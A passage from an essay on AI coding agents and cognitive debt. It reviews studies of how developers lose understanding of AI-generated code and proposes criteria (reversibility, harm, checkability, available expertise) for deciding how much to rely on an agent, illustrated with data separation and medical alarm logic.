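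In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their code, while others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent's users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they scored much lower on questions about their own code (by more than 0.8 standard deviations). Everyone then had to extend their game without the agent. Its former users did slightly better overall, apparently only because they had started from more complete programs. They did worse than chatbot users whose programs were equally complete.

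In the same study, when both groups used the agent, students with weaker programming skills produced games as accurate as the stronger students' but understood their games less well. This partly supports the third premise, because a working program was no longer a sign that its author could judge it. The study used GPT-4.1, and a newer agent would probably further narrow the difference between novices' and experts' programs.

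Professionals report similar effects. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) covered 26 aspects of programming, and control over design and architecture had one of the four largest drops when developers used AI. Developers also reported losing track of what their code was for more often. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of respondents named reduced understanding of generated code as a problem. One interviewee who had used AI to build a project with unfamiliar technology could verify how the project behaved but not its code. Yet 19 of the 20 interviewees said they build some understanding before they delegate unfamiliar work, and 15 of them do it by asking an AI for explanations.

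### Cognitive debt, and systems that nobody fully understands

Cognitive debt is the gap that forms when a system changes faster than its team's understanding of it. Margaret-Anne Storey (2026), a software engineering researcher, describes a student team on her course that built a product quickly. By the seventh or eighth week, the students could hardly change anything without breaking something else. They blamed messy code, but Storey found that nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts should work together. Naur would have said that the team had lost its theory. This is one teacher's diagnosis of one team, and she accepts that the code may have been messy too.

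Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, adds a second gap, intent debt, which is the absence of recorded goals, constraints and reasons. If nobody at the shop remembers how the payment queue works, the shop has cognitive debt, and an agent could help by explaining the code. But that explanation won't supply the team's reason for choosing a queue if nobody wrote it down. Storey warns that documentation written by AI can make a team feel it understands a system when it doesn't. She cites research by Shaw and Nave, who found that people who adopt AI answers with little scrutiny become more confident even when the answers are wrong.

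Goedecke also makes the obvious reply that engineers have always worked on systems they only partly understood. Storey agrees, saying software development has never depended on one person understanding everything, only on a team sharing enough understanding to make changes safely. But she thinks AI has changed how fast the gap in understanding can grow and how hard it is to detect.

Old systems also differ in that somebody usually understood each part when they wrote it, even if no one ever understood the whole. When agents write code that nobody reads, there may be parts that no person has ever understood. But the reply still limits what a sceptic can demand. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) defines cognitive debt as the gap between the understanding people have and the understanding their work requires. If agents reliably take over line-by-line changes, people need to know less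 about the lines, but they still need to know enough to decide whether the payment code may write to the ledger.

The size of the problem is hard to judge. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh and found that 99.1% had accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, and 93.1% had used an AI solution they couldn't afterwards explain. These figures include anyone to whom this had happened even once, and most programmers have probably accepted a colleague's faulty code too. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports on an October 2026 survey, which found that agents had moved the main bottleneck to debugging, comprehension and maintenance. Undo, which sponsored the survey, sells AI tools for finding the causes of software faults and so benefits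 from that conclusion.

### Rules about who has to understand the code

Rules range from StrongDM's ban on human review to aviation's requirement that engineers check either the generated code or the tool that produced it. Storey suggests that software teams consider requiring at least one person to fully understand each AI-generated change before it ships.

Storey's proposal would take a lot of reviewers' time on a team whose agents make hundreds of changes a day. Reviewers could also miss architectural faults, because they can understand every line of a change without knowing that it undoes a deliberate decision.

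A company could instead require a senior engineer's approval. Ayende argues in *Using AI agents in long-lived software projects* that reviewers are just rubber-stamping changes unless they have a mental model of how data moves through the system and how its components relate. But Latif and colleagues found that developers' understanding of AI-generated code depended on whether they had written it themselves or shared its conventions with their team, not on their seniority. So approval from a senior engineer who has never worked on the payment system may be worth less than approval from a junior colleague who has.

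The finding about conventions also suggests an easier safeguard, which is to require an agent to follow a structure the team already uses everywhere. People can then find their way around code they didn't write and may notice when something is in the wrong place.

Ayende rarely looks at code he will soon throw away. But he works on systems that have to last for decades, and he thinks it is "genuinely insane" to have agents write, test and review the code for such a system among themselves if the system matters. Within a single system, too, some decisions need far more scrutiny than others.

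### Four criteria applied to three decisions

Four criteria help to settle how much to rely on a tool for a particular decision:

- Reversibility: how much it would cost to change the decision later, including any damage that new code can't undo.
- Harm if wrong: who would suffer, and how badly, before someone noticed.
- Checkability: whether a test, measurement or proof could reveal the mistake in advance.
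- Availability of someone who can judge: whether the team has, or could hire, a person who would recognise a bad choice.

The possible harm determines how much assurance a decision needs, and checks and expert judgement can provide that assurance. Reversibility matters most when a mistake does little harm before someone discovers it. Scoring each criterion and adding up the results would therefore be wrong.

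| | Web framework for an internal tool | Separation of customers' data | Alarm logic in a medical device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | An agent can rewrite the tool in days | The team can change the code but can't take back leaked records | An update can fix the device but can't undo an injury |
| Harm if wrong | Staff put up with slow or awkward pages | One customer reads or alters another's records | A patient deteriorates and nobody comes |
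| Checkability | Staff can try it | Automated tests can find most gaps | Tests and proofs cover the stated rules, but not whether the rules are right |
| Someone who can judge | Many web developers could, but it hardly matters | An experienced engineer, perhaps hired for a day | Clinicians and safety engineers together |
| Reasonable reliance | Let the agent choose | Let the agent propose and build, and have an expert approve | Let people decide, with the agent's help |

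The internal tool might be a page where the shop's staff print packing labels. Almost any popular framework would do, and if the agent picks a poor one, the shop can replace it as long as the orders are in an ordinary database. An owner who paid an architect to choose the framework would be trusting the agent too little. But the agent shouldn't have the same freedom to decide who can log in, even to an internal tool, because the labels show customers' addresses.

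A company that sells one booking system to many clinics needs to keep their data separate, and there are three common ways to do it. The company can give each clinic its own database, which limits most mistakes to one clinic but means applying every update to every database. It can keep all the bookings in shared tables and have the database enforce rules about which rows each clinic can access. Or it can use shared tables without those rules and rely on the program to filter by clinic in every query. If the program needs that filter in 300 places and the agent forgets one, a receptionist may see another clinic's patients.

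All three designs look identical in a demonstration with one clinic. A better test is to create two invented clinics, log in as each, and try to read and change the other's data through every page and every table. Another check can reject any new table that has no access rules. With checks like these, Moltbook would probably have found its fault before Wiz did. The checks can still miss copies of the data, such as those in backups, error logs or a spreadsheet export. An engineer who has dealt with such leaks would ask about these copies, so the company should have one approve the design and the tests before it stores real patients' data. The agent can do the building, so a small company would have to pay only for the review.

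Suppose the alarm logic belongs to a bedside monitor that measures blood oxygen and sounds whenever the level falls below 90%. If a restless patient's readings dip below that for five seconds at a time, 40 times a night, the nurses will get 40 false alarms and might stop hurrying. Making the device wait ten seconds before it sounds would prevent those alarms, but it would also delay the alarm for every real emergency by ten seconds. An agent could prove that the alarm always sounds after ten seconds below 90%, but deciding whether ten seconds is safe for a premature baby takes medical knowledge.

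Some of the design choices are harder to spot. If the sensor slips off, a program that keeps the last good reading will keep showing a healthy 97%. If the alarm runs inside the same program as the display, the alarm will stop working when the program freezes. Tests that only feed in a series of oxygen readings would miss both faults. An agent could be very useful here, for example by searching for sequences of events in which the alarm fails, and it might find some that the engineers had overlooked. But the manufacturer needs people who can judge whether the list is complete and who will take responsibility for the device. A company that can't find such people shouldn't be making the monitor, however good its agent is.
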